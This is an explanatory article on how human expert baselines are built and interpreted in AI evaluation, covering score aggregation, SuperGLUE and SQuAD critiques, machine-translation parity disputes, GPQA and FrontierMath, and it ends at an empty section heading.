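# Human expert baselines for judging AI systems, including systems that outperform the experts

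## What an expert baseline is and why it is used

An expert baseline is a measurement of how well skilled people do on a task that an AI system also attempts. Researchers recruit people with the relevant training, often called baseliners, give them the same questions or assignments as the system, and mark both by the same rules. The practice is decades old in games because a machine could play directly against a champion. IBM's Deep Blue played Garry Kasparov at chess, and IBM's Watson played Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* Most skilled work has no champion or match rules, so researchers have to choose the people, the items and the conditions, and then decide how to combine the experts' uneven results into one number.

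Without a human score, a percentage mostly reflects how hard the test's writers made the test. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, keeps two private sets of questions in chemistry and biology. People with PhDs in those fields, or comparable professional experience, average 48% on the chemistry set and 38% on the biology set (elsewhere the institute puts biology at 40–50%). A model's score of 55% would be mediocre on a school exam, but on either of these sets it would be above the expert average. A high score can also be below the human baseline. The Winograd Schema Challenge tests whether a system can tell which noun a pronoun refers to: if a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too small, what is too small? *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues, 2023) reproduces results for one version of the test, on which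 Google's PaLM 540B scored 95.9% and the human baseline was 100%.

The people in a human baseline have to take the same test as the AI system. Ivanova (2024), in *Toward Best Research Practices in AI Psychology*, observes that researchers often assume, without direct evidence, that humans would do well on a test, and asks them to try the exact items and wording on people. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, also say that accurate claims about an algorithm depend on rigorously comparing it with humans on the same task.

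### Three roles for an expert

Experts can have three roles in an evaluation. They can do the task, which produces the baseline; write the reference answers, which graders treat as correct; or judge finished work, ideally without knowing who or what made it. Reports tend to call all of these people "experts", although a weakness in each role harms the evaluation in a different way.

*TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, chose and prepared its human baseliners carefully. It recruited 24 people with directly related research experience and paid each of them to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. The baseliners worked under the same limits on time and computing power, had the same AI model to write their code, and could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

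As systems improve, this is usually the first role a baseline can no longer fill. Once two systems outscore everyone in the sample, the baseline cannot show which is better. Barton (2026), in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, describes how the company Mercor hired 12 junior accountants to do simplified versions of tasks from its accounting benchmark. They averaged about 37%. Eighteen months earlier, the best models had scored below that. By October 2026, several models scored at or near 100%, and the accountants' average could no longer help in choosing between them.

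Reference answers can stay useful for longer, because their writers can take a week over a question, look things up and check one another. But it is harder to notice when reference answers fail. A system loses the mark when it is right and the reference is wrong, so errors in the reference answers limit the score that even a fully correct system can get. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) gave 117 people questions from nine published benchmarks, and the people agreed with the official answers only 69.7% of the time. For one item, participants judged whether the sentence "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" is supportive. The official label is "unsupportive", but their average rating was 69 on a scale where 100 means definitely supportive. The team recruited participants online and deliberately picked subjective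 subjects such as humour and morality, so the 69.7% figure can't be used to estimate the error rate in a chemistry test, for example.

As AI systems improve, experts' ability to judge work tends to remain useful longest, since people can often check work that they could not have produced. A mathematician may follow a proof they would never have found. But this depends on the subject. Companies often show two versions of a web page to random visitors to learn which one works better. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) reports that 15 experts who tried to predict the winners of 50 such tests were right 48.5% of the time, about the same as chance, so their judgment was already unreliable before any improvement in AI systems.

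### Why explanations need experts too

A system can answer correctly for the wrong reasons. In natural language inference, a system must decide whether a second sentence follows from a first. Tedeschi and colleagues review experiments in which models did surprisingly well without seeing the first sentence. The models had learned the habits of the crowdworkers who wrote the items, who used a negative word whenever they needed a contradiction, for example. The Winograd puzzles had a similar flaw. Ivanova recounts that models still beat chance after researchers deleted the candidate nouns, which should have made the puzzles unanswerable.

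Evaluators cannot detect faulty reasoning behind a correct answer with an answer key alone. They can sometimes detect it by reading the system's stated reasons, though these need not match the process that produced the answer. Explanations are hard to mark because two good teachers may explain the same theorem in a different order and at different length, so there is no single text to compare a third explanation with. Evaluators therefore collect explanations from experts and ask other experts whether these or the system's are better, or have experts grade both.

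Reasons are harder to check than verdicts, even when rules specify what a sound justification must contain. *RGDT-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can apply written rules to texts such as contracts and regulations, and justify the result. Human reviewers checked 360 responses and agreed with the benchmark's automatic labels on every final decision. Agreement fell to 87.1% on whether the model had judged each condition in a rule correctly, and to 81.5% on whether it had combined the conditions properly.

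### Turning several people into one score

The same set of expert answers can give at least four defensible human scores. For example, three experts might take a ten-question test on which expert A solves questions 1 to 6, B solves 3 to 8, C solves 1, 2, 7, 8 and 9, and nobody solves question 10.

| Human score | How to compute it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Mean of 60%, 60% and 50% | 57% |
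| Best individual | The highest single score | 60% |
| Majority | Questions that at least two of the three solve | 80% |
| Solved by anyone (union) | Questions that at least one solves | 90% |

A system that solves seven questions scores above the experts' average and the best individual, but below the majority and the union, so it could accurately be described as either better or worse than the experts.

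The four figures correspond to different practical situations. The average is the score an employer can expect from an expert picked at random, and the best individual score is what the employer can get by knowing in advance whom to pick. The majority score describes a panel that votes. Voting helps only when the members are more often right than wrong. Three independent experts who each have a 60% chance of being right reach 65% together, while three with a 40% chance drop to 35%. To reach the union score of 90% in practice, somebody would have to recognise the one right answer among three, a skill the test did not measure.

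The union also grows with the number of people. If each person has a 30% chance of solving a problem, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of ten solves it is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024), in *H-ARC*, found a similar effect on ARC, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. About ten people tried each of the 400 evaluation puzzles. The average success rate was 64.2%, but 98.8% of the puzzles were solved by at least one person. The participants were crowdworkers, so this is a general human baseline rather than an expert one. The choice between the average and the union also determines whether a model beat the human teams on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

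Some benchmarks define the baseline differently. *TasteVal* uses the best of at least two human attempts on each task. This is a tougher standard than the best individual overall, because a different person can win each task. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of small games without instructions, counts the moves a player needs. It tests ten members of the public on each game, ranks those who finish a level, and uses the upper-median performer, for instance third place out of four or five. This keeps one brilliant player from setting the standard, but the baseline reflects only players who finished the level.

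Before calculating a baseline, evaluators have to decide who belongs in the sample. In *Quantum-Audit* (2026), a test of knowledge about quantum computing, people answered only 30 selected questions from the benchmark. All participants together averaged 57.2%, and the experts among them averaged 74.6%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 84%, above both averages, but a model at 65% would have been above the overall average and below the expert one. Self-declared expertise is weak evidence of skill. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compared models with people at working out whether "they" refers to one person or several. Crowdworkers who had declared expertise in English scored 68.5%, those who had not declared it scored 69.0%, and a group of local students scored 80.8%.

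### Few experts, and experts who disagree

Experts are expensive, so studies use few of them and the human score has a large sampling error. In Barton's study, accuracy ranged from 0% to about 90%. If the 12 accountants' individual averages had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the standard error of their mean would be 30/√12, or about 9 points, and a 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 18% to 56%. This uncertainty doesn't affect the comparison with a model that scores 100%, but it would make it unclear whether a model that scores 45% is better than the accountants.

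Luck can inflate the best individual's score. If 12 people each have a 50% chance of answering each of 20 questions correctly, the top scorer will get about 68% on average, despite having no more ability than the rest. Dropouts can also shift the result. Of the 946 people who started on the ARC evaluation puzzles, 242 did not complete the session. LeGris and colleagues calculated that the average score would be 55.9% if the dropouts had failed every puzzle they skipped and 68.9% if they had solved them all.

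Another check is inter-expert agreement, which is how often independent experts give the same answer or verdict on the same item. The raw percentage can be misleadingly high because some agreement happens by chance. If two judges each pass 90% of essays, they will agree on 82% by chance alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Statisticians correct for this with measures such as Cohen's kappa, which is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. Judges who agree on 91% of those essays have a kappa of only 0.5. Krippendorff's alpha works on a similar scale. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) explains that an alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance-level agreement, and a negative value means systematic disagreement. Unlike some other measures, alpha can be calculated even when judges skip items.

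Low agreement among experts may mean that the question is vague or the experts are unreliable. High agreement doesn't guarantee that they are right, because they can make the same mistakes. The 15 experts who did no better than a coin flip on 50 web-page tests agreed with one another well beyond chance, with an average kappa of 0.53, but they shared mistakes, and a majority vote among them got only 24 of the 50 right. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* reports a correlation of 0.54 between their answers. The usual formula for the number of independent opinions in a group of n people with correlation ρ is n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), which here gives 15/8.56, or about 1.8. With only 50 tests, the experts' exact accuracy is uncertain, but the overlap between their answers is clear.

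### The human scores on SQuAD and SuperGLUE

Much of the present caution about human baselines comes from experience with two language benchmarks, SQuAD and SuperGLUE. SQuAD, released in 2016, tested whether systems could find the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage. SuperGLUE, released in 2019, combined ten tests of language understanding. Each had a public ranking that included a human score, and by 2023 that score had fallen to 8th place on SuperGLUE and 30th on the second version of SQuAD. People began to speak of superhuman language understanding. Tedeschi and colleagues then examined how the human scores had been produced.

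On seven of the ten SuperGLUE tasks, people answered only a fraction of the questions given to the systems. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, they answered 100 out of 3,245. They scored 89.0%, and the best listed system scored 92.4%. A score of 89% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 3 points, so sampling error alone could account for the gap. Most tasks combined annotators' answers by majority vote, but one on word meanings averaged the scores of individual annotators. The first version of SQuAD treated one worker's answer as the human attempt and the other workers' answers as the truth, so its "human performance" score measured agreement between workers.

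None of these people would count as experts for an expert baseline, and some had little reason to try hard. Pay ranged from $3.60 an hour on one reading task to $23.75 on others, and was unpublished for a few tasks. SQuAD's organisers advised workers to answer five questions in two minutes. Some of the answer keys were also wrong. In one passage, an art collector dies at 81, but the key lists "At the age of 81" and "80 years old" as correct and "81" as incorrect. A careful reader loses marks on such an item, whereas a system trained on thousands of examples from the same source can learn the quirks of the people who wrote the key.

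Tedeschi and colleagues concluded that the claims of superhuman ability lacked support, but that the evidence did not show humans to be better either. They were criticizing how performance was measured, so their conclusion does not imply that the much stronger models of 2026 would lose a fair comparison. They asked benchmark makers to publish who the annotators were, what they were paid and how each one answered, so that others could recompute the human score. Reporting standards such as *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) now include similar requirements, though *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) still found important details missing from language-technology papers of 2023 to 2025.

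### Performance and competence

Even with a large sample and a correct answer key, a gap between people and a machine may come from something other than ability. Cognitive scientists, following the linguist Noam Chomsky, distinguish competence, the underlying knowledge, from performance, the use of that knowledge on a given occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies the distinction to machines, using infants and animals as examples. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, yet they stare longer at an object that floats without support, so the dropping probably comes from poor motor control. In other cases, removing a suspected obstacle does not help. Researchers taught a chimpanzee sign language in case its vocal tract was all that prevented it from speaking, but it still did not acquire the grammar.

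Test performance can overstate or understate ability. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the examples of a student who passes by cheating and a student who knows the material but fails from nerves. A language model may similarly fail because it handles an awkward prompt or a required answer format badly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points to unequal comparisons in which people get instructions and practice trials while the model gets only the question. SuperGLUE's comparison favoured the systems, which were trained on whole datasets, while annotators practised on 20 or 30 examples for most tasks.

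Ying and colleagues call a system "human-level" if it matches people's accuracy and "human-like" if it matches their patterns of error and doubt. Equal scores show only that a system is human-level. The researchers argue that the spread of human answers is itself the right standard for questions of humour or moral permissibility, where there may be no correct answer, but they see no point in copying human mistakes when proving theorems.

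A buyer may not need to know whether a system understands its task, as long as the test closely resembles the job. A firm that pays for invoice processing wants correct invoices, and can leave it to others to ask whether the software understands bookkeeping. Firestone separates the engineering goal from the study of minds, and Ivanova accepts that testing what commercial systems can reliably do has practical value. Understanding matters more when the buyer wants to rely on the system for work that the test did not include. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that users and policymakers care little about any particular mathematics benchmark and want to know whether the system can do mathematics, because that determines whether it can file taxes or price insurance. For a regulator worried about dangerous abilities, the serious mistake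 may be trusting a low score that came from a clumsy prompt, since the next user may write a better one.

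## Machine translation: claims of parity with professional translators

In March 2018 Microsoft announced that its software translated news from Chinese into English as well as professional translators did. Translation is hard to measure against an expert baseline because a sentence has many correct translations and no answer key can settle which of two good ones is better, so a person has to read and judge both. Microsoft's critics found problems with both the translators who set the baseline and the judges.

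In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan, Aue and colleagues at Microsoft (2018) used a test of 2,001 Chinese sentences from news articles. The test came from WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, which runs a yearly contest between translation systems. The team ordered a new human translation from an agency and hired bilingual crowd workers, 15 in each round, to score it alongside the output of several systems. Workers saw one Chinese sentence and one English translation at a time, in random order and without the rest of the article. They moved a slider between 0 and 100 to rate how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning. To catch careless workers, the team mixed in translations it had deliberately damaged.

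The team defined parity as the absence of a statistically significant difference between a system's scores and those of the human translation. In the main comparison, with at least 1,827 scores for each version, Microsoft's best system averaged 69.0 and the agency's translation 68.5, which met that definition. WMT's older human reference translation averaged 62.1. On each of three other samples of the test, the agency's translation scored higher than every Microsoft system, but never by a significant margin. Hassan and colleagues did not claim that their system was better than the translators or free of errors, or that the result applied to other languages or kinds of text. They released their data, which allowed two other teams to re-examine the result within months.

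### Whole articles instead of single sentences

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, replaced the crowd workers with professional translators from ProZ, an online marketplace for freelancers. The translators had 13.7 years of experience on average and received about $189 each for rating 55 articles and 120 sentences. Each saw the agency's translation next to the one from Microsoft's best system, without knowing which was which, and picked the better one or declared a tie. Four judged accuracy with the Chinese text in view. Another four saw only the two translations and judged which was better English.

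Professional translators judging the accuracy of single sentences preferred the machine in 49.5% of 208 comparisons and the human in 41.4%, a gap that chance could explain. They reached the same verdict as the crowd workers had on the same isolated sentences. On whole articles, they preferred the human in 52% of 200 comparisons and the machine in 37%, a significant difference. Those who judged the quality of the English preferred the human version for both single sentences and whole articles.

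Judges can notice inconsistent translations when they read a whole article, but not when they see only one sentence. In one article, the human translator called an app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout. Microsoft's system, which translated each sentence separately, called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move".

Microsoft's definition of parity is also easier to meet when a study is small or noisy. In this experiment, the accuracy judges chose the human article 104 times out of 178 (58%), excluding ties. If they had made only 60 choices and split them in nearly the same proportion, 35 to 25, the p-value would have been about 0.25 and the system would have counted as equal to the translators.

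### Where the texts came from and who judged them

Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, found that only about half of the Chinese sentences in the test came from Chinese news. The rest came from English articles that translators had put into Chinese for WMT, so Microsoft's system was translating them back into English. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, which makes it easier for a machine to translate. In samples of equal length from this test, the original Chinese had a 13% higher ratio of distinct words to total words than the translated Chinese.

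To measure the effect, Toral and colleagues had two professional translators and three bilingual language-technology researchers rank the agency's, Microsoft's and Google's translations of 503 sentences. The judges worked through each article in order and could see the neighbouring source sentences. The team converted the resulting 6,675 pairwise judgments into scores, where higher is better, using TrueSkill, a method for rating competitors from the results of their contests.

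| Sentences and judges | Agency's translation | Microsoft's system | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originally English, all judges | 0.772 | 1.059 | No |
| Originally Chinese, all judges | 1.939 | 1.199 | Yes |
| Originally Chinese, professionals only | 2.247 | 1.197 | Yes |
| Originally Chinese, researchers only | 1.324 | 0.940 | No |

The researchers were more lenient toward the machine translation than the professionals were. They also agreed less with one another, with a kappa of 0.13 against 0.25 for the professionals, although neither figure is high. When Toral and colleagues reanalyzed Microsoft's own crowd scores using only the sentences originally written in Chinese, the human translation had a significant lead there too. Including the sentences originally written in English had hidden this evidence against parity.

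Some of the human translations were also poor. The agency wrote "take a look of" a library, misspelled Los Angeles and left the word "loft" out of a sentence about a loft. Toral and colleagues suspected that the translator was inexperienced or had lightly corrected a machine's output. Both professionals ranked Microsoft's version of the loft sentence above the agency's, so they weren't simply favouring whatever sounded human.

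The two teams later jointly tested how much the choice of translator matters. For *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020), they bought a second translation of the originally Chinese articles from a different agency, which edited it heavily to make the English flow. Professionals who judged the accuracy of whole articles preferred this second translation to Microsoft's by 50% to 41%, a difference that was not statistically significant. They preferred the first agency's translation to the second's by 64% to 27%. One of the researchers also looked for errors in 150 sentences without knowing who had translated them. At least one word was missing in 37 sentences of the first human translation, 56 of the machine's and 69 of the second human translation. On accuracy, Microsoft's system was therefore either behind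 professional translators or level with them, depending on the agency.

These were small studies of one language pair, with four or five judges per experiment and one person counting errors, but a larger evaluation in another language supports the same conclusion. In 2018, WMT's judges scored an English-to-Czech system above the human translation, although the organisers warned against calling this parity. In 2019, WMT used only original source texts and gave judges the surrounding document, and the human translation scored significantly higher than the same system. Läubli and colleagues report that the human lead, in standardised scores, was 11–22% when judges rated isolated segments and 39% when they rated whole documents.

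### Marking errors instead of giving a score

When judges give a translation a single score out of 100, each must decide how much a clumsy phrase matters compared with a wrong word. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) instead asked professional translators to highlight every error, name its type and say whether it was major or minor, a method called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). In the Google team's version, lower scores are better. A major error usually adds 5 points and a minor one 1 point, so a sentence with one major and two minor errors scores 7. A garbled sentence adds 25 points and a small punctuation error 0.1.

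The team applied this to entries from WMT's 2020 contest: 1,418 segments (roughly, sentences) from English to German and 2,000 from Chinese to English. There were ten versions of each text, some of them human. Six professionals worked on each language pair, three per segment, with the whole document in view. For comparison, the team also asked crowd workers and a separate group of professionals to rate the same translations on a scale from 0 to 6. The ranks of the human translations moved a good deal:

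| Human translation | WMT's own judges | Crowd workers, 0–6 scale | Professionals, 0–6 scale | Professionals marking errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, version B | 1st | 1st | 1st | 1st |
| German, version A | 4th | 2nd | 2nd | 2nd |
| German, free paraphrase | 10th | 5th | 3rd | 3rd |
| English, version A | not rated | 2nd | 1st | 1st |
| English, version B | 9th (last) | 7th | 2nd | 2nd |

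The two middle columns give the cleanest evidence on rater skill in this dispute, since both groups used the same scale and could read the whole document. But the professionals gave three ratings per segment and the crowd workers only one, so some of the change may come from less noise. Linguists had produced the free paraphrase by rewording an existing German translation as much as they could. Freitag and colleagues believe that less skilled judges marked it down because they prefer literal translations, which are easier to check against the source.

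The gap between people and machines also looked larger when raters marked individual errors. For translation into German, the best human version averaged 0.75 error points per segment and the best system averaged 2.02. For translation from Chinese, the figures were 3.43 and 5.03. Most of the difference came from mistranslated words and phrases. However, the human translators added material that was not in the source more often than the machines did, and they also left more out when translating from Chinese, perhaps because they were willing to give up some accuracy for a smoother text.

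This kind of evaluation is expensive. Freitag and colleagues estimated that a reliable ranking needs about 950 professional ratings per system for English to German and 3,700 for Chinese to English. WMT's human judgments are cheaper, but most of the automatic metrics the study tested (programs that score translations) agreed with the professionals' ranking better than those judgments did.

### Human translations outside the top group

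By 2025 WMT had adopted much of what the critics had asked for. All source texts were originals, judges saw whole documents or long passages, and most judges were professional translators, linguists or experienced raters. For most languages, judges used Error Span Annotation (ESA), marking major and minor errors before giving a score from 0 to 100. In three of the subject areas, the organisers also picked harder texts using a program that predicts difficulty.

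In the 2018 dispute, better judging favoured the human translators, but by 2025 it no longer did so reliably. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the human translation was in the top cluster, the group of statistically tied leaders, for only 6 of 15 language pairs. It was in the second cluster for English to Chinese, the third for English to Czech and English to Russian, and the fourth for English to Serbian. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system in 14 pairs. Human translators still led clearly in some languages. The human translation into Icelandic, for example, was alone in the top cluster, 20 points ahead of Gemini.

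A human translation can rank below machine output because the machine translated well or because the human translated poorly. The organisers note that different partners paid for different languages and used different agencies, which may have made quality uneven, and that good translations are hard to get even from professionals, especially for texts chosen to be difficult. The judging also varied. A paid "expert crowd", selected for performance on a work platform, judged the Russian and Serbian translations, and the organisers list only one annotator for English to Czech. Where several annotators scored the same items, the correlation between them ranged from 0.17 for Maasai to 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic, and was 0.23 for Chinese. Any single ranking could therefore be wrong, but it is harder to explain in this way why human translations fell behind in nine of 15 language pairs, judged by several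 different groups of people.

*Experts, Errors, and Context* found that accuracy errors accounted for most of the gap between machines and the better human translations in 2020. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports that systems now surpass the human reference on accuracy, but warns that accuracy alone gives an incomplete picture of quality. Kocmi and colleagues raise a similar doubt about fiction, the genre with the highest top scores in 2025, because judges who look for errors may reward a translation that has none but loses the author's voice. Specialised writing may still be an exception to machine parity. In spring 2025, WMT (2025) described general translation between widely used languages as nearly human in quality, but the consistent use of technical terms in science, finance and law as far from solved.

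The old problem of ties now arises in comparisons between machines. In a sample of eight systems, WMT's ratings put seven in a single cluster. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* reran the ESA protocol on the same systems and found six clusters, and seven with its own more detailed protocol. The systems had looked equal largely because the first measurement was too coarse to separate them.

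### When the reference is worse than the system

Many automatic metrics score a system by how closely its output resembles a human reference translation, so a system can lose marks for translating better than the reference. Kocmi and colleagues observe that metrics with a reference usually match human judgment more closely when the reference is good, and that metrics without one are safer when it is poor. To choose which systems people would evaluate, they combined five metrics for most languages. Two used the human translation, and the other three worked from the source text instead. Two of those three were AI systems acting as judges.

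Even the combination was a poor substitute for human judges. A system called Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but human judges rated it considerably below the leading systems. Developers can train a system to score well on the metrics, and the organisers note that some participants had used one of WMT's metrics as a training reward.

For its 2026 task on automatic scoring, WMT (2026) stopped relying on human translations written from scratch. It announced that some language pairs would probably have no reference translations, and that any references would be machine translations either corrected by people or selected and reviewed by software. WMT calls the second kind "pseudo-references". For the main contest, WMT (2026) planned to keep people as judges and give them more to do. They would evaluate every submitted system except obvious failures,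 and compare translations with one another.

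## Science and mathematics questions: GPQA and FrontierMath

Questions with one correct answer avoid much of the trouble that translation causes. An expert writes the answer once, and a program can then check any number of human and AI answers against it. But the expert may get the answer wrong, and on a very hard question few other people can spot the mistake.

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), which David Rein and colleagues released in 2023, is a set of four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A specialist should be able to answer questions that are too hard for a clever non-specialist with a search engine.

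### How experts wrote and checked GPQA

A specialist wrote each question, and a second specialist in the same subject tried to answer it. The writer could then revise the question once before a third specialist tried it. Three skilled people from outside the subject also attempted each question. In a post on an NYU website, one of GPQA's creators writes that each question took roughly two hours of paid work, with 30 minutes for writing, 15 for each expert's attempt and 20 for each outsider's. Pay averaged almost $100 an hour, and the set cost about $120,000 to produce, not counting the creator's own salary.

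From the New World's *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark* describes the outsiders as PhD candidates in other fields. They could search the web freely and earn large bonuses for correct answers. They spent an average of more than 35 minutes on each question, compared with the planned 20.

GPQA's makers paid outsiders to attempt the questions in the hope that they would fail. According to LabIndex, a catalogue of AI benchmarks, the makers wanted the questions for experiments on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising an AI system that knows more than its supervisor. Those experiments need questions with known answers that the supervisor can't look up. The experts' results are evidence that a question has a correct answer, and the outsiders' results are evidence that searching won't find it.

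The experts got 65% right and the outsiders 34%. Random guessing gives 25%, so if people guessed whenever they didn't know, the experts knew about 53% of the answers and the outsiders about 12%.

AI models have now surpassed both human scores. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3% on GPQA Diamond, the 198-question subset that most developers use. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because scores have saturated, according to its *GPQA Diamond* page. As of 1 September 2026, the top three models it had tested scored between 94.7% and 95.45%, a difference of one or two questions.

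The experts' 65%, which people often compare with these scores, comes from all the questions GPQA's makers collected, before any filtering. Diamond contains only questions that both checking experts answered correctly, or that one answered correctly while the other made a clear mistake. On that subset the same experts averaged 81.3%, according to LabIndex. The selection rule raises this average because at least one of the two experts had to be right on every question, so it could not have fallen below 50% however hard the questions were. A new pair of experts would probably score lower. Neither human figure is therefore a clean baseline for Diamond, although today's models are far enough ahead that this does not change the ranking.

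### Wrong answers in the key

GPQA used the checking experts' answers both as the human score and as a test of the answer key. These uses conflict because when an expert disagrees with the key, either may be wrong, so an expert score of 65% could mean that up to 35% of the questions were faulty. GPQA reports that in a quarter of the disagreements, the expert admitted or described their own mistake in comments. Counting those cases as agreement with the key raised the agreement rate to 74% and left up to 26% of the questions in doubt.

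Errors in an answer key limit the score a system can earn with correct answers, and they can also put an expert ahead of a system that knows more. Suppose a test has 100 questions and the key is wrong on 10 of them. An expert answers 80 of the other 90 correctly. On 8 of the miskeyed questions, the expert makes the same mistake as the key's writer and gets the mark. On the other 2, the expert is right and loses the mark. The expert therefore scores 88 but is right on 82. A system that is right on 97 questions, with all 3 of its errors on correctly keyed ones, scores 87, one point below the expert despite giving 15 more correct answers. A system that answered every question correctly would score 90, and scoring higher would require wrong answers that match the key.

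In the NYU post, one of the benchmark's creators argues that a test with errors is still useful below its ceiling, because evaluators can stop comparing models once they reach it. This seems right for comparing models with each other, as long as they master the sound questions first. The argument is weaker for comparing models with people, because experts who learned from the same textbooks as the writer of the answer key may share that writer's misconceptions.

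Some faulty questions still have a predictable answer. One GPQA physics question asks for the "Kraus operators" of a quantum state, but only a process that acts on states has such operators. The question also contains an incorrect formula. A physicist who contacted the creator could still tell which option the writer meant. Past the ceiling, models improve partly by getting better at guessing the intended answers to faulty questions.

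The filtering raises Diamond's ceiling above 74%, but some wrong keys may remain because two experts can agree with one by accident. LabIndex reports that the research group Epoch AI has estimated that about 8% of the Diamond questions, or 16 of the 198, may be invalid. At 96.3%, GPT-6 Astra misses about 7 questions, so if the estimate is right, it agrees with the key on at least 9 of the 16 doubtful ones. Those questions may have only harmless typing errors, or the estimate may be too high. In either case, scoring another point on this test is no longer strong evidence of knowing more chemistry.

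### The FrontierMath competition

FrontierMath is much harder. Mathematicians wrote and vetted several hundred original problems for Epoch AI. The problems range from upper-undergraduate level to ones that challenge winners of the Fields Medal, one of the top prizes in mathematics. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours. Each has a definite answer, often a whole number, that a program can check. OpenAI paid for the benchmark's development and has exclusive access to part of it.

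In 2025 Epoch AI held a competition at MIT to measure how well people do on FrontierMath. About forty people took part, in eight teams of four or five. To enter, they had to show exceptional ability, for example with a PhD or a very strong undergraduate record in mathematics competitions. The teams had 4.5 hours for 23 problems. They could use the internet and write code, but could not use generative AI or contact anyone outside the team. The top three teams won $1,000, $800 and $400, and the other participants received $150 each, about $33 an hour.

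Seven of the 23 problems were "general" problems that a clever undergraduate could attempt. The other 16 were "advanced" problems in topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory. Epoch chose the advanced problems to suit the participants because it wanted to compare reasoning, and it thought models would win easily if breadth of knowledge counted. Teams earned two points for each advanced problem, one for each general problem, and an extra point for each area in which they solved at least one problem. The published percentages count every problem equally, so a team that spent an hour on a two-point problem may have improved its chances of a prize while lowering the human baseline.

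The average team solved 19% of the 23 problems, and most teams solved between three and six (13% to 26%). OpenAI's o4-mini-medium solved five (22%), less than one problem more than the average team. Together, the teams solved eight (35%), including all five that the model solved. Epoch described the model and the average team as roughly level, and 23 problems are too few to support a much finer comparison.

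The human score of 19% is probably too low for a well-chosen team. Epoch had wanted all-expert teams, but most were about half undergraduates, and no team had specialists in all four advanced areas. The 35% figure favors people, because they got eight attempts at each problem and the model got one. Epoch's best guess for human performance on the competition problems was between 20% and 30%.

### From 23 problems to the whole benchmark

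Epoch gave a different range, 30% to 50%, for the human baseline on the full benchmark. The reason for the jump is that the competition had proportionally more research-level problems. FrontierMath sorts its problems into tiers by difficulty, and Epoch recalculated the scores as if the competition had contained the same mix as the full benchmark of the time:

| Difficulty | Problems in the competition | Share of the full benchmark | What one problem is worth after reweighting |
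|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 (undergraduate) | 4 | 20% | 5 points |
| Tier 2 (graduate) | 3 | 40% | 13.3 points |
| Tier 3 (research) | 16 | 40% | 2.5 points |

The reweighting raised the average team's score from 19% to about 30%, and the combined score from 35% to 52%. Epoch then applied the same method to o4-mini-medium, which gave a predicted score of about 37% on the full benchmark. The model actually scored 19%.

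The method was fragile because, as the table shows, three Tier 2 problems account for 40% of the total. Five correct answers can add up to 37% only if they include two of those three, which are together worth almost 27 points. Epoch suspected that the easier competition problems were also easier than others in the same tiers. That would inflate the human scores as well as the model's. If it inflated both in the same proportion, the human range would be roughly 15% to 27% instead of 30% to 52%.

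More time might push the human figure back up, since Epoch thought people might do substantially better without the 4.5-hour limit. Participants who answered a survey had spent about 40 minutes on their favourite problem, while the model took between 5 and 20 minutes on a problem. So 30–50% is best read as an informed guess, rather than a measurement, of what strong mathematicians could do in favourable conditions.

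Models have since scored well above the whole range. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 38% on Tiers 1–3, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that in 2026 Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4, a later set of exceptionally difficult problems. Stronger models have come out since, and in September 2026 Epoch AI's *AI in math* listed GPT-6 Astra as the leader on mathematics benchmarks overall.

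The scores of 87% and 88% are for a corrected version of FrontierMath. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people checked the flags, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* page. These 147 problems made up 42% of the benchmark, which expert mathematicians had written and vetted. The teams at MIT worked on problems from the uncorrected version, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the new ones.

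These errors may have made the old version seem harder than it was. In October 2025 Epoch counted that models had solved 57% of its problems at least once, and some of the rest may have gone unsolved because of errors rather than difficulty. One public problem, for example, had a mistake in its statement. Several models had correctly answered the problem as printed, but their answer differed from the one its author had intended.

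### Questions a model may have seen

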